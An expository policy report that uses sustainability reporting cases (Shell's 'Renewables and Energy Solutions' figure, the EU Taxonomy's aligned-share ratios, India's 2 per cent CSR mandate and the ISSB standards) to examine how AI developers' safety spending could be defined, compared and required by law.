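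Voluntary use also lets people find out which indicators work before anyone has to comply. GRI spent three years testing and consulting on G3 with more than 150 organisations from 30 countries. Lawmakers can then borrow from the result. GRI (2024) reports that its standards and the mandatory European ones are highly interoperable on companies' impacts, and attributes this to close cooperation while the European standards were being drafted. A company that already reported under GRI had therefore done some of the work needed to comply when the law took effect.

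On the other hand, GRI's founders won companies over partly by offering an alternative to regulation, so the guidelines may also have helped companies argue that a law was unnecessary. It is unclear from the history which effect was stronger. The EU adopted its first directive on non-financial reporting 14 years after GRI published its first guidelines. A similar delay would make an AI template much less useful.

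AI already has a kind of voluntary template in the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. It opened in February 2025, and 24 organisations reported in the first round. Saeri and colleagues report that reviewers found the answers vague, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. A second version in May 2026 replaced open-ended questions with structured ones, but it still has no question about which AI risks an organisation faces or which measure addresses which risk. Investors made roughly the same complaint about early GRI reports, and more precise questions would help.

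A template for safety spending could begin with a much narrower task than GRI's. It would have to settle what counts as safety work, what total to divide safety spending by and which period to cover. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, so a trial could be quick. But each of those companies would also have more influence over the definitions than any single company had over GRI's, and if one refused to take part, the comparison would lack a large share of the data.

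A voluntary template would probably make spending figures comparable among developers willing to use it, but it would do little about those who aren't. It could require a list of serious incidents next to the spending figure, so that developers could not complete the report with only good news. Some would still leave incidents out, as the mining companies did, but they would be breaking a rule they had publicly agreed to follow.

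## Counting green investment: Shell's own category and the EU Taxonomy

Energy companies report how much of their investment goes to clean energy. That share is probably the closest equivalent in sustainability reporting to the share of an AI developer's spending that goes to safety, because a high figure makes the company look good and the figure depends heavily on what the company counts. Shell defined its own category, while the European Union defined one by law in a system called the EU Taxonomy.

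### What Shell counted

In its annual report for 2021, Shell put $2.4 billion of its $19.7 billion capital spending (12 per cent) under the heading "Renewables and Energy Solutions". Capital spending pays for things that last for years, such as wind farms and pipelines. Global Witness, a campaign group that owned shares in Shell, objected to the heading in its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023). It sent the complaint on 1 February 2023 to the SEC, the US regulator that polices what listed companies tell investors.

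The heading covered wind and solar power, but also hydrogen, carbon capture, carbon credits, and buying natural gas and selling it to customers. Global Witness cites an outside estimate that only 4 per cent of the electricity Shell delivered in 2021 came from its own renewable plants, while 30 per cent came from gas. The rest came from third parties, and some of that may have been renewable.

Global Witness searched Shell's filings for spending on renewable energy alone and found it only in the part of the annual report that followed the EU Taxonomy. Shell listed $288 million there for solar power, wind power and the installation and repair of renewable equipment. That is 1.5 per cent of its capital spending, about an eighth of the share it reported under its own category.

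Some of the other $2.1 billion paid for hydrogen and carbon capture rather than gas, though Global Witness considers those false solutions too. Shell had also warned that its Taxonomy figures left out trading, joint ventures and early-stage businesses, and Global Witness could not estimate what Shell spent on trading renewable electricity. The share for renewables was therefore somewhere between 1.5 and 12 per cent. Only Shell could give the exact figure, so the complaint is strongest as a demand for a breakdown.

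People have misread the category's name. Global Witness cites a New York Times article that described Shell's planned spending of $2 billion to $3 billion a year as money for wind, solar and clean power plants. Shell had promised that amount for renewables and energy solutions together, according to Hart Energy's *Activist group accuses Shell misleading investors renewables*. A reader who knew only the name could easily make the same mistake.

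Global Witness made two legal arguments. The first was that American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors by omitting important facts, so Shell could break the law by reporting a correct total without saying how much of it was gas. The second was that international accounting rules require a company to divide up its business in its accounts roughly as its managers do when they make decisions. Shell had put one executive in charge of renewable generation and another in charge of a portfolio made up mostly of gas and trading, which suggests that it already had separate figures. The accounting argument would apply well to AI, because a developer that gives its alignment researchers and its content moderators separate budgets can't plausibly claim that it can't report them separately.

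### Shell's reply

Shell told reporters it was confident its disclosures complied with all SEC requirements, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Its chief executive, Wael Sawan, also defended the category. According to the energy news site Recharge, he said that "gas and power are symbiotic" and that Shell could not separate the two businesses because of how much overlap there was in the way it ran them.

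This has some merit, since gas plants can supply electricity when the wind drops, and the same traders may deal in both gas and electricity. But BP, a rival, published separate figures for 2021 of $3.18 billion for gas and $1.56 billion for low-carbon energy. BP also had to decide how to separate the two, and it counted power trading under gas. That is the cautious choice, much like Anthropic's decision to count evenly shared work as capability work.

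Sawan and his finance chief, Sinead Gorman, also pointed to green spending elsewhere in the company. This added to the confusion, because each figure covered a different category.

| Category | Amount or share of capital spending | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Wind, solar and renewable equipment | $288 million (1.5 per cent) | 2021 |
| Renewables and Energy Solutions | $2.4 billion (12 per cent) | 2021 |
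| Renewables and Energy Solutions | about $3.5 billion | 2022 |
| "Renewables", in Gorman's account | more than $4 billion | 2022 |
| "Energy transition" investments | more than a third | 2023 plan |
| "Low-carbon energy solutions" | $10 billion to $15 billion | 2023 to 2025 |

The $3.5 billion figure comes from the German broadcaster DW, and the last row comes from Morningstar's *Shell and BP among firms accused of greenwashing over renewable energy*. Shell planned to invest $23 billion to $27 billion in total in 2023, so a third of that would be at least $7.7 billion. Low-carbon energy solutions would average $3.3 billion to $5 billion a year. A reader who assumed these names meant roughly the same thing could be wrong by a factor of two.

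Even the contents of a single category were unclear. *At most 14% of Shell's investments to renewables in 2022*, by the shareholder campaign group Follow This, quotes a passage from Shell's 2021 report that includes electric vehicle charging in the company's integrated power business, which was under the disputed heading. Sawan said in 2023 that charging belonged to Shell's marketing division. Shell may have moved it or divided it between the two. The "at most" in the Follow This title is a good way for an outsider to report such a figure, because it treats the company's total as an upper limit.

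The SEC declined to comment on the complaint, and no outcome appears to be public. The SEC can investigate a complaint or decide not to pursue it, so the silence is weak evidence about whether Shell broke any rule. Shell (2026) kept the heading, which accounted for $391 million of $6.0 billion, or 6.5 per cent, in the last quarter of 2025.

### Eligible and aligned activities

The EU Taxonomy lists economic activities and the tests each must meet to count as environmentally sustainable. Article 8 of Regulation 2020/852, the law that created the Taxonomy, requires companies covered by the EU's sustainability reporting rules to publish how much of their turnover, capital spending and operating spending relates to activities that qualify.

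An activity is *eligible* if it is on the list and *aligned* if it also passes the tests. Gas-fired power is on the list, so a gas plant is eligible however much it emits. A high eligible share mostly shows that a company works in an industry the list covers.

An aligned activity must make a *substantial contribution* to at least one of six objectives: limiting climate change, adapting to it, protecting water, moving to a circular economy, preventing pollution and protecting biodiversity. Detailed criteria define a substantial contribution for each activity. A gas power station qualifies if it emits less than 100 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle, although looser limits apply to some plants that receive permits by the end of 2030. Global Witness cites median estimates of 469 grams for gas and 12 for wind, so a typical gas plant would far exceed the 100-gram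 limit.

The activity must also do *no significant harm* to the other five objectives. A hydroelectric dam emits little carbon but can stop fish from migrating, so its owner has to take measures to let them through. Finally, the company can count the activity only if it meets *minimum safeguards*, which means having procedures to respect human rights and workers' rights.

The company has to prove all this. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/73* (2026), a company may not report an activity as sustainable unless it can show that the activity meets every no-harm criterion. Shell's own category had no such requirement, and anything Shell put in it counted.

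### The ratios

The main ratio for investment is

aligned share = capital spending on aligned activities ÷ total capital spending.

The denominator covers what the company added to its physical and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation. Suppose an electricity company invests €200 million in a year:

| Project | Spending | Eligible | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm that passes every test | €50 million | yes | yes |
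| Three-year upgrade of an old dam, under an approved plan | €15 million | yes | yes |
| New dam that blocks migrating fish | €35 million | yes | no |
| Gas plant above the emission limits | €60 million | yes | no |
| Oil storage tanks | €40 million | no | no |

The eligible share is 80 per cent (160 ÷ 200) and the aligned share is 32.5 per cent (65 ÷ 200). If the company defined its own green category, it could leave out only the oil tanks and report 80 per cent.

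The old dam counts even though it doesn't pass the tests yet, because a company can include spending under a plan to bring an eligible activity up to standard, normally within five years, if management has approved the plan and the company has published it. Without this rule, a company that spent several years cleaning up a factory would get no credit until it finished. Companies could count work they never complete, so the rules require them to correct their earlier figures if the plan stops meeting the conditions. An AI developer that wanted credit for a multi-year safety project should have to accept the same requirement, because otherwise it could announce the project, raise its reported share and then give the chips to another team.

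Operating spending has a much narrower denominator. It includes research and development, building renovation, short-term leases, maintenance and repair, but leaves out most other running costs, such as fuel. If the electricity company spends €1 billion on running costs, perhaps only €50 million of that is in the denominator. If €20 million of the €50 million goes to maintaining the wind farm, the aligned share of operating spending is 40 per cent, although only 2 per cent of all running costs went to the wind farm.

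The narrow version has a reasonable justification. A utility's fuel bill could be so large, and change so much with the price of gas, that it would hide any change in maintenance or research spending. A similar argument supports dividing safety computing by research computing alone, without the computing that serves customers. Either ratio misleads people if a headline reports it as a share of everything the company spends.

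### What companies have reported

By the end of October 2024, 2,180 companies had reported how much of their activity was aligned with the EU Taxonomy, according to a draft of the amended rules from the European Commission (2025). They classed €250 billion of capital spending as aligned in the second year of reporting, which covered 2023, up 34 per cent from an implied total of about €187 billion in 2022. Aligned turnover grew by 25 per cent to €764 billion.

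These totals don't show what share of investment was aligned, because they are reported without total investment. The growth is also hard to interpret. Companies may have built more wind farms and efficient factories, but inflation, better paperwork and more companies reporting would also raise the total. An industry total for AI safety spending would have the same problem, and it would almost certainly rise every year while developers' budgets were growing so fast.

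A low share is also hard to interpret. The Commission acknowledges that companies have struggled to show that they meet some of the no-harm criteria. A factory that meets these criteria but lacks the records to prove it therefore counts the same as one that fails them. This lowers the ratio, whereas Shell's broad category raised its figure.

The $288 million that Global Witness found for Shell in 2021 may be eligible spending that had not gone through all the tests for alignment, because companies began reporting their full Taxonomy ratios only in January 2023. If so, the aligned amount could have been lower. The figure also covers only three activities, so it isn't Shell's overall Taxonomy ratio. Global Witness used the Taxonomy to find a clearly labelled number, a more modest use than the law intended but perhaps the most practical one.

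### Simpler rules from 2026

According to *A Delegated Regulation to Simplify and Clarify* (2026), a summary by the law firm BCLP, companies complained that the reporting duties were too complex and the no-harm criteria hard to interpret. For example, one criterion required companies to screen their products for a very large number of hazardous substances, including some that their suppliers had no legal duty to tell them about. A manufacturer that bought thousands of parts could have spent heavily on screening and still failed to prove that its products complied.

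In July 2025 the Commission adopted amendments that dropped the general criteria for that group of substances. The changes also cut the number of data points by about 64 per cent for non-financial companies and 89 per cent for financial ones, according to *Sustainability delegated act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal* (2026) from WPK, the German chamber of auditors. The amendments entered into force on 28 January 2026 and apply from the start of that year. For reports on 2025, companies may use either the old or the new rules, according to HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU Taxonomy Delegated Act enters into force* (2026).

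The most important change is a materiality threshold. A company no longer has to assess activities that together make up less than 10 per cent of the denominator. It must still keep them in the denominator, report the unassessed amount separately, name the sectors involved and explain why they are not material. The electricity company could skip assessing the €15 million dam upgrade, which is 7.5 per cent of its investment. It would report 25 per cent aligned and 7.5 per cent unassessed, so readers would know that the true aligned share was between 25 and 32.5 per cent.

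Companies can skip assessing their operating spending if it isn't material to their business, provided they publish the total and explain why. Banks and other financial companies have a broader exemption until the end of 2027. They can avoid the calculations by stating in their management report that they claim no activities as environmentally sustainable under the Taxonomy. A similar option might suit smaller AI developers, who could skip a costly calculation but would give up the right to advertise what share of their spending goes to safety.

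The 10 per cent threshold would be a bad rule to copy, however. If it applied to research computing, a developer that used 6 per cent for safety, as Anthropic did, could leave all its safety work unassessed. It would also have let Shell leave out its wind and solar spending, provided that everything it left out came to less than a tenth of the total, and Global Witness might have had no figure to cite. An AI threshold should instead be a fraction of the safety total. At 10 per cent, a developer that claimed 6 units of safety computing out of 100 could skip detailed assessment of small projects that added up to less than 0.6 units.

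The case for keeping the detail is that it makes the ratio comparable. Two utilities that each report 30 per cent are making similar claims only if they used the same emission limits and the same standard of proof. When regulators remove a criterion, they can also change what the ratio means over time. A factory that failed only the chemicals test in 2025 might pass in 2026 without changing anything, and its owner's aligned share would rise.

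Still, some of the cost did little to make companies easier to compare. If two companies can't find out what is in their suppliers' parts, a strict rule about those parts makes both report zero, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. Details are useful only if a company can establish them and an outsider can check them. The Commission kept several such details, including the requirement to count unassessed activities in the denominator, so a company can't raise its ratio by leaving them out.

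### The AI equivalents of gas

Shell could include gas in its category because gas has a real connection to renewable power. Security, content moderation and training models to follow instructions have a similar connection to AI safety. A developer could count them as safety spending with some justification, and they could make up most of the total it reports.

Security is probably the easiest to test. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stops thieves from running it without safeguards. But it also protects the developer's most valuable property, and any software company would pay for basic security anyway. A substantial-contribution test could count only protection for the weights that goes beyond what the company uses for its ordinary code and that outside testers fail to break under agreed conditions. Like the emission limit for gas plants, this test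 would give a pass-or-fail result that someone outside the company could check.

Content moderation serves different purposes. A classifier that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon clearly serves safety, but one that stops a shop's chatbot from swearing mostly protects the shop's reputation. The rules could list the severe harms that count, and a developer could then classify each filter by what it blocks. This would be worth the effort because filters use a lot of computing power. In Dean and Larsen's example company, they use as much as all the non-capability research.

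Training models to follow instructions is the hardest of these to divide between safety and commercial spending. Shell's wind farms and gas trading desk are separate businesses with separate costs, even if the same managers oversee them. When one training run serves both safety and customers, there is only one cost to report, so Sawan's claim that he couldn't separate two activities would be more convincing from an AI developer.

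A substantial-contribution test alone would let in too much of this work, because many commercial training runs improve some measure of safety. A no-significant-harm test could exclude work that also makes models much more capable. Dean and Larsen's proposal to count work with any capability benefit as capability work is a very strict version of the second test. It would be hard to game, but it would deny credit for safety methods that customers like, so developers might prefer methods that are less useful but easier to count.

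One compromise is to report disputed activities separately, as the Taxonomy requires for gas and nuclear. A reader who thinks gas doesn't belong in a green category can then subtract it. An AI developer could do the same with instruction training. If it reported 6 per cent for work that passed the strict tests and another 9 per cent for instruction training, readers could choose between 6 and 15. If it reported only 15, they would be in the same position as Shell's investors, unable to subtract the part they disputed.

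Developers could also be required to meet minimum safeguards, such as having a procedure for reporting serious incidents, before claiming any safety share. These conditions would have to be few and clear, because failing even one would reduce the developer's figure from 6 per cent to zero.

Some tests for AI safety spending would be less precise than the Taxonomy's, because a safety evaluation only samples what a model might do, whereas an inspector can measure the carbon dioxide leaving a chimney. For research that may not produce results for years, the rules would have to rely on the project's stated aim and methods, which a company can write to suit the criteria.

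The tests would also not cover how a company uses the result. Global Witness describes a Dutch wind farm planned by a joint venture that included Shell. At least a quarter of its power was to go to a hydrogen plant supplying a refinery. The wind farm could pass every Taxonomy test and still help to produce petrol. Similarly, a method for detecting dangerous behaviour is real safety research even if the developer uses it mainly to release a more powerful model sooner.

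## India's rule that companies spend 2 per cent of profit on social responsibility

The EU Taxonomy makes companies report a green share but doesn't set a target for it. India's Companies Act of 2013 set large companies a target of spending 2 per cent of their profit on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning charitable, social and environmental work beyond what other laws require. India was the first large economy to do this, so its experience is the best evidence on what could happen if lawmakers set a target for AI developers' safety share.

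### The duty under section 135

Section 135 of the Act covers any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, annual sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million (about $770,000 in 2016). *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) reports that about half of listed companies meet the profit threshold, while only about a quarter meet each of the other two.

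A company over any threshold must spend at least 2 per cent of its average net profit over the previous three years. Qualifying activities range from education, health and poverty relief to the arts and university technology incubators. Spending in the normal course of business doesn't count, nor does spending that benefits the company's own employees or a political party. A board committee of three directors, at least one of them independent, proposes a policy, recommends how much to spend and monitors the projects.

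At first, a company that spent less than 2 per cent only had to publish its reasons. If it gave none, it risked a fine of 10,000 rupees, plus 1,000 a day. Dharmapala and Khanna read the first-year reports of 53 of the largest companies and found that about a third had spent the full 2 per cent. Nearly all the others gave reasons, often unconvincing ones, such as a lack of time to find worthy causes.

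Amendments that took effect in January 2021 made the spending compulsory. The amended section, which TaxGuru reproduces, still requires a company to give reasons for a shortfall, but the company must now also transfer the unspent sum to a government fund within six months. If the sum belongs to an ongoing project, the company can instead put it in a special account and spend it within three years. A company that does neither faces a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less.

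Suppose a company made profits of 400, 500 and 600 million rupees in the last three years. The average is 500 million, so it has to spend 10 million this year. If it spends only 7 million, it could once have explained the shortfall. Now it has to transfer the remaining 3 million, and the penalty for not doing so is 6 million. The penalty is capped at 10 million, which makes it much weaker for very large companies. A company that withheld 500 million would pay only 2 per cent of that amount.

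The three-year average protects companies from a sudden jump in required spending after one good year, but it would work badly for a fast-growing industry. Suppose an AI developer's research budget triples every year, and was $1 billion, $3 billion and $9 billion over the previous three years and is $27 billion this year. A rule that it spend a third of its average budget over the previous three years on safety would require $1.4 billion, only about 5 per cent of this year's budget.

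### Low spenders rose and high spenders fell

India's securities regulator had required the 100 largest listed companies to disclose their CSR spending a year before section 135 took effect. Dharmapala and Khanna could therefore compare the years before and after for the 55 companies that published complete figures and made a profit in both.

| Companies | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (rupees) | Total, 2015 (rupees) |
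|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 that began below 2 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 1.5 per cent | 14.1 billion | 22.6 billion |
| 10 that began at 2 per cent or more | 2.7 per cent | 2.2 per cent | 16.4 billion | 13.0 billion |

Total spending rose by about 16 per cent, but the ten high spenders' cuts cancelled 40 per cent of the other companies' increase.

Some of the ten might have cut back anyway, because a company that spends unusually much one year often spends less the next. Dharmapala and Khanna tested this with the companies that began between 1 and 2 per cent. The typical company spent about 1 per cent, so if companies were only returning to typical levels, this group should have cut its spending. Instead, the group raised its spending by 0.4 percentage points. Spending had also varied widely in 2014, whereas in 2015 many companies spent almost exactly 2 per cent. This is good evidence that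 the target led companies below it to spend more, but weaker evidence about its effect on the ten above it. Chance could still explain part of their fall, and the law applied to every large company, leaving none for comparison.

A later study, *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023), also found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the law reduced their spending afterwards, which makes the fall more credible.

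Dharmapala and Khanna suggest that generous companies had been buying a reputation. If a good company gives 4 per cent and its rivals give nothing, customers can tell them apart. Once the law pushes the rivals up to 2 per cent, the good company might need to give 8 per cent to stand out as clearly, and it may decide that this isn't worth the money. Companies could also have come to see 2 per cent as a natural stopping point simply because it was in the law. An executive quoted by Columbia Business School said that boards now discussed "does it count as CSR" rather than what their companies did.

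The main change among smaller companies was that many reported CSR spending for the first time. Using data on nearly 4,000 companies from 2012 to 2015, Dharmapala and Khanna estimate that the law made affected companies 33 percentage points more likely to report any CSR spending. However, most companies did not have to disclose this spending before 2015, and the study counts missing figures as zero, so some may have been giving for years without reporting it. When Dharmapala and Khanna used only reported figures, they still found an increase equal to about 15 per cent of average spending.

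### Relabelling and the quality of projects

A company can also meet a spending target by relabelling money it would have spent anyway. The evidence for this in India is indirect. Dharmapala and Khanna found that affected companies became less likely to advertise, which suggests that some moved money from advertising to CSR. Rajgopal and Tantri found that companies that had spent voluntarily before the rule advertised more after it, probably to win back the attention their giving used to attract. Both results fit the idea that companies treated CSR partly as marketing.

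*Beyond disclosure*, a conference paper on the Indian law, examined whether the money did any good by comparing the environmental, social and governance ratings of Indian companies with those of similar companies abroad from 2010 to 2018. The Indian companies' ratings improved both for policies and targets and for actual results, especially social ones.

Of the companies that had spent less than 2 per cent, 87 per cent increased their spending and 29 per cent reached the target. Ratings improved much less where the money went to political causes or to the owners' family trusts, which are hard for outsiders to examine. They rose strongly only at companies whose CSR committee was independent and expert. *Beyond disclosure* used three tests of committee quality: mostly independent members, an independent chair and a CSR expert. At 43 per cent of companies, the committee met none of them. The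 paper can't prove that good committees caused the better ratings, because companies that already cared about results may have been more likely to appoint them.

Neither this paper nor Dharmapala and Khanna's covers the years since 2021, when companies could no longer explain a shortfall instead of spending the money. The compulsory rule may have further increased spending by the companies that spent least, but it also gives them more reason to choose whatever project they can pay for before the deadline.

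### The cost to shareholders

Investors disliked the rule. Manchiraju and Rajgopal (2017) estimate in *Does Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Create Shareholder Value?* that it lowered the share prices of affected companies by an average of 4.1 per cent. They compared these companies with similar ones not covered by the law around eight dates connected with it, according to Columbia Business School. Dharmapala and Khanna compared companies just above the profit threshold with those just below it on a single date, 6 August 2010, when the press first reported the plan. They estimate a fall of 2.6 to 3.3 per cent, though it is only marginally significant.

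A company that gives up 2 per cent of its profit every year should lose about 2 per cent of its value, or less if the spending reduces its tax. The larger falls suggest that investors also expected other costs, such as consultants' fees and managers' time. They also imply that companies near the threshold gained almost nothing from CSR. Companies that advertised heavily did better, perhaps because their customers noticed the CSR work.

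This evidence suggests how hard companies will resist a target, and 2 per cent of profit is far less than some researchers have proposed for AI. The evidence doesn't measure the benefit to the people who used a new school or clinic.

### The proposal for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. They argued that problems such as a model giving false but convincing answers would probably not disappear as models grew and might take breakthroughs to solve, so the work had to begin well before the danger arrived.

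They described a third as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but did not derive the number or define which costs count. Their category is broad and includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, as well as making models safe.

No developer or law appears to have adopted the share. The best-known commitment is slightly older. In mid-2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Because the pledge was a fixed amount, it would equal only 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power if the total grew tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team leading this research in May 2024. Gan also points out that the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets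 no amount of computing power for safety research.

The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum is in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. It suggests requiring companies to use about 5 per cent of their computing power for safety research at first and perhaps 25 per cent later. The later requirement is much stricter than the one-third proposal, because the 25 per cent is a share of all computing power and another 70 per cent would have to serve customers. That would leave 5 per cent for everything else, so safety would take five sixths of research computing.

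If Bengio and colleagues' target of one third applied to research computing, Anthropic would have to raise its safety share from 6 per cent to 33. With total research computing fixed at 100 units, capability research would fall from 94 units to 67. But Anthropic could also keep all 94 and raise safety research from 6 units to 47 by taking computing power from serving customers, so the target alone doesn't determine whether capability research slows down.

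### Would a floor work for AI safety?

One argument for a spending floor is that it makes the lowest spenders spend more. This happened in India, and total spending by the large companies rose even though the highest spenders cut theirs. It is also much easier to check whether a company spent 2 per cent of its audited profit than to judge whether a literacy project taught people to read.

One argument against a spending floor is that companies already above it may cut back. This probably applies to AI developers too, since they also use safety to build a reputation. If the floor were 5 per cent of research computing, Anthropic, at 6 per cent, would be one of the high spenders and could cite the legal minimum to tell its shareholders that it was already doing enough. A floor well above current spending would avoid this for now, because no company could cut its spending and still comply, but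 it would also meet the most resistance.

A spending minimum also discourages efficiency. A developer that found a way to run its safety tests with half the computing power would have to spend the savings on something else that counted, or fall below the minimum. The best level of spending may also change over time. Gan's model follows a company through the period when AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts, and assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe if nothing changes. Raising safety research from 5 per cent of computing power to a constant 14.8 per cent reduces that chance to 58 per cent. Starting at 25.8 per cent and later returning to 5 per cent reduces it to 52 per cent, with the same loss to customers. These numbers depend on assumed risks and aren't forecasts, but they show how a constant minimum could forbid a better plan.

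Several findings from India depend on conditions that don't apply to AI developers. The increase in the number of companies spending anything came from thousands of firms, most of which had reported no spending before. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, and at least some of them already pay for safety research, so a required minimum would prompt fewer companies to start spending. India also bases its requirement on profit and exempts companies that make a loss, but an AI developer can lose money while building something dangerous. A minimum for AI safety spending would need to be based on research spending or computing power instead.

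The fall in share prices may not carry over to AI developers either. Indian companies near the threshold seem to have gained almost nothing from CSR, but safety research can make an AI model more reliable and easier to sell. A spending floor would therefore cost developers less, and they could more easily meet it with work they wanted to do anyway. In Gan's model, fixing a constant share for safety research before anyone knows how well it works loses little unless the research also advances capabilities.

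The most important difference between Indian social spending and AI safety spending is probably who receives it. Dharmapala and Khanna doubt that many Indian companies invented their spending, because a charity that never received its grant would probably object. When a developer uses computing power for its own safety research, there is no outside recipient to object to a false report. The AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the code and results, with limited exceptions, so that a company using its safety allocation for capability research would be helping its competitors. Companies might then keep their most advanced methods out of the experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the models that matter most. The proposal would also let companies meet the minimum by donating computing power to outside safety nonprofits, which could complain if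 it never arrived.

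## The ISSB: one standard, written for investors

A legal minimum for safety spending would work only if the figure meant the same thing at every company. Sustainability reporting has struggled to produce comparable figures, partly because it had too many standards. By the late 2010s, a company could choose among the GRI standards, the industry standards of the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), the climate recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), and others. Investors who wanted a simpler answer could buy ratings from specialist agencies, but these often disagreed about the same company. In 2021 the IFRS Foundation set up the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) to write one set of standards for investors everywhere.

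### Why the ratings disagreed

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies in 2014. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, and individual pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Credit ratings, which judge whether a company will repay its debts, have a correlation of about 0.99. Sustainalytics, one of the six, placed some companies in its top tenth that another agency rated below average.

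To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories, such as water and lobbying, and estimated how much each category contributed to each agency's rating. They attributed 56 per cent of the disagreement to differences in *measurement*. For example, two agencies might both assess how a company treats its workers, but one looks at how many leave and the other at how many sue. Another 38 per cent came from differences in *scope*, such as when one agency considers lobbying and another ignores it. The remaining 6 per cent came from differences in *weight*, the importance an agency gives each category.

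This split depends on how broad the categories are. If each category contained only identical indicators, the agencies would share no categories and all their disagreement would count as scope. Berg and colleagues got consistent results with a second set of categories based on SASB's, so the finding doesn't depend on their own list, but both lists group different indicators together.

A rating of AI developers could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developer A devotes 9 per cent of its research computing power and 8 per cent of its research staff to safety, while developer B devotes 6 per cent of its computing power and 12 per cent of its staff. An agency that measures safety effort by computing power would rank A first, and one that measures it by staff would rank B first, even though both would be using accurate figures. An agreement to report "safety effort" therefore means little unless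 developers also agree on a unit and a method.

Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency scored a company highly in one category, it tended to score it highly in the others. Raters might similarly favor a developer with a reputation for caution, for instance by accepting its doubtful projects as safety work.

Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardised ratings because these would lock in an imperfect measure and give companies a single target to manipulate. The 2022 paper does, however, describe potential benefits from standardising what companies disclose. An AI disclosure standard could specify how to calculate the share of research computing used for safety without setting the share that earns a good grade.

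### What the ISSB standards require

The ISSB built its standards from existing ones, though GRI remained separate. It took over SASB's 77 industry standards, each a short list of topics and measures for one industry, after responsibility for them passed to the IFRS Foundation in 2022. It also drew on the work of the TCFD, the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the Integrated Reporting Framework, according to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026).

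The first standard, IFRS S1, covers all sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could reasonably be expected to affect a company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. The second, the ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), applies the same test to climate. Both have four parts, which S2 fills in as follows:

- *Governance*: who on the board is responsible for climate risks, how often they receive information, and whether they have considered trade-offs in major decisions.
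- *Strategy*: what the risks and opportunities are, what the company plans to do about them, how they affect its finances, and how well it would cope in different climate scenarios.
- *Risk management*: how the company finds, ranks and monitors risks, and whether it has changed its method since the last report.
- *Metrics and targets*: greenhouse-gas emissions, several other standard measures, and progress towards any targets.

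Under the strategy heading, a company has to explain how it is resourcing its climate plans and give quantitative and qualitative information about its progress on plans from earlier reports. The progress requirement would be valuable for AI. If it had applied to OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for research on superintelligent AI, OpenAI would have had to report its progress, and outsiders might have learned before OpenAI disbanded the team whether the researchers were getting the computing power they were promised.

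A company that meets every requirement of the ISSB standards must make an "explicit and unreserved statement of compliance", according to the IFRS Foundation's *Applying IFRS S1 when reporting only climate-related disclosures* (2025). Readers can therefore suspect that a company without such a statement has left something out.

The ISSB can't require companies to use its standards, but governments and stock exchanges can. Partnership on AI's *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* reports that laws and listing rules increasingly require the main sustainability standards, including the ISSB's. The board's December 2025 amendments to S2 concern greenhouse-gas emissions, not spending.

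### Capital deployment

One of the standard measures in S2 is *capital deployment*, which paragraph 29(e) requires companies to report. CGMA's *What are the requirements for disclosure of climate-related financial information?* summarises it as the amount of capital expenditure, financing or investment deployed towards climate-related risks and opportunities. It is the closest measure in the ISSB standards to a safety spending figure.

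It is much less precise than the EU Taxonomy's ratio, because it has no list of activities and no tests for what counts. If a power company replaces an old substation for $100 million, including $10 million to raise it above flood level, the company could argue that it spent $10 million on climate risk, since it needed a new substation anyway, or $100 million, since the whole project makes its network safer in a flood. Likewise, Shell could have argued for reporting either its $288 million for renewable equipment or its $2.4 billion for renewables and energy solutions.

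Other requirements leave as much to the company as the one on capital deployment does. The IFRS Foundation's *Application of paragraph 29(a)–(c) of IFRS S2*, a paper for a group that discusses how to apply the standards, notes that some requirements use undefined terms and call for judgement.

Even the unit is unclear, because the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Illustrative Guidance* gives it as currency, but both of its examples are percentages. One is the percentage of annual revenue that a company invests in research on lower-carbon products. That percentage is easy to convert to dollars because revenue is in the audited accounts. If a company with revenue of $5 billion reports 2 per cent, it spent $100 million. Anthropic's 6 per cent can't be converted because the total it refers to is not public. A developer could solve this by also reporting safety spending as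 a share of revenue, although that share would fall whenever revenue grew faster than safety spending.

An AI standard should not copy the phrase "risks and opportunities". The phrase makes sense in climate reporting, where a factory for electric cars is an opportunity that also reduces emissions. For an AI developer, the main opportunity is to build and sell more capable models. Reported spending on "AI-related risks and opportunities" could therefore include almost the whole budget, and the company racing hardest to build such models might report the largest amount.

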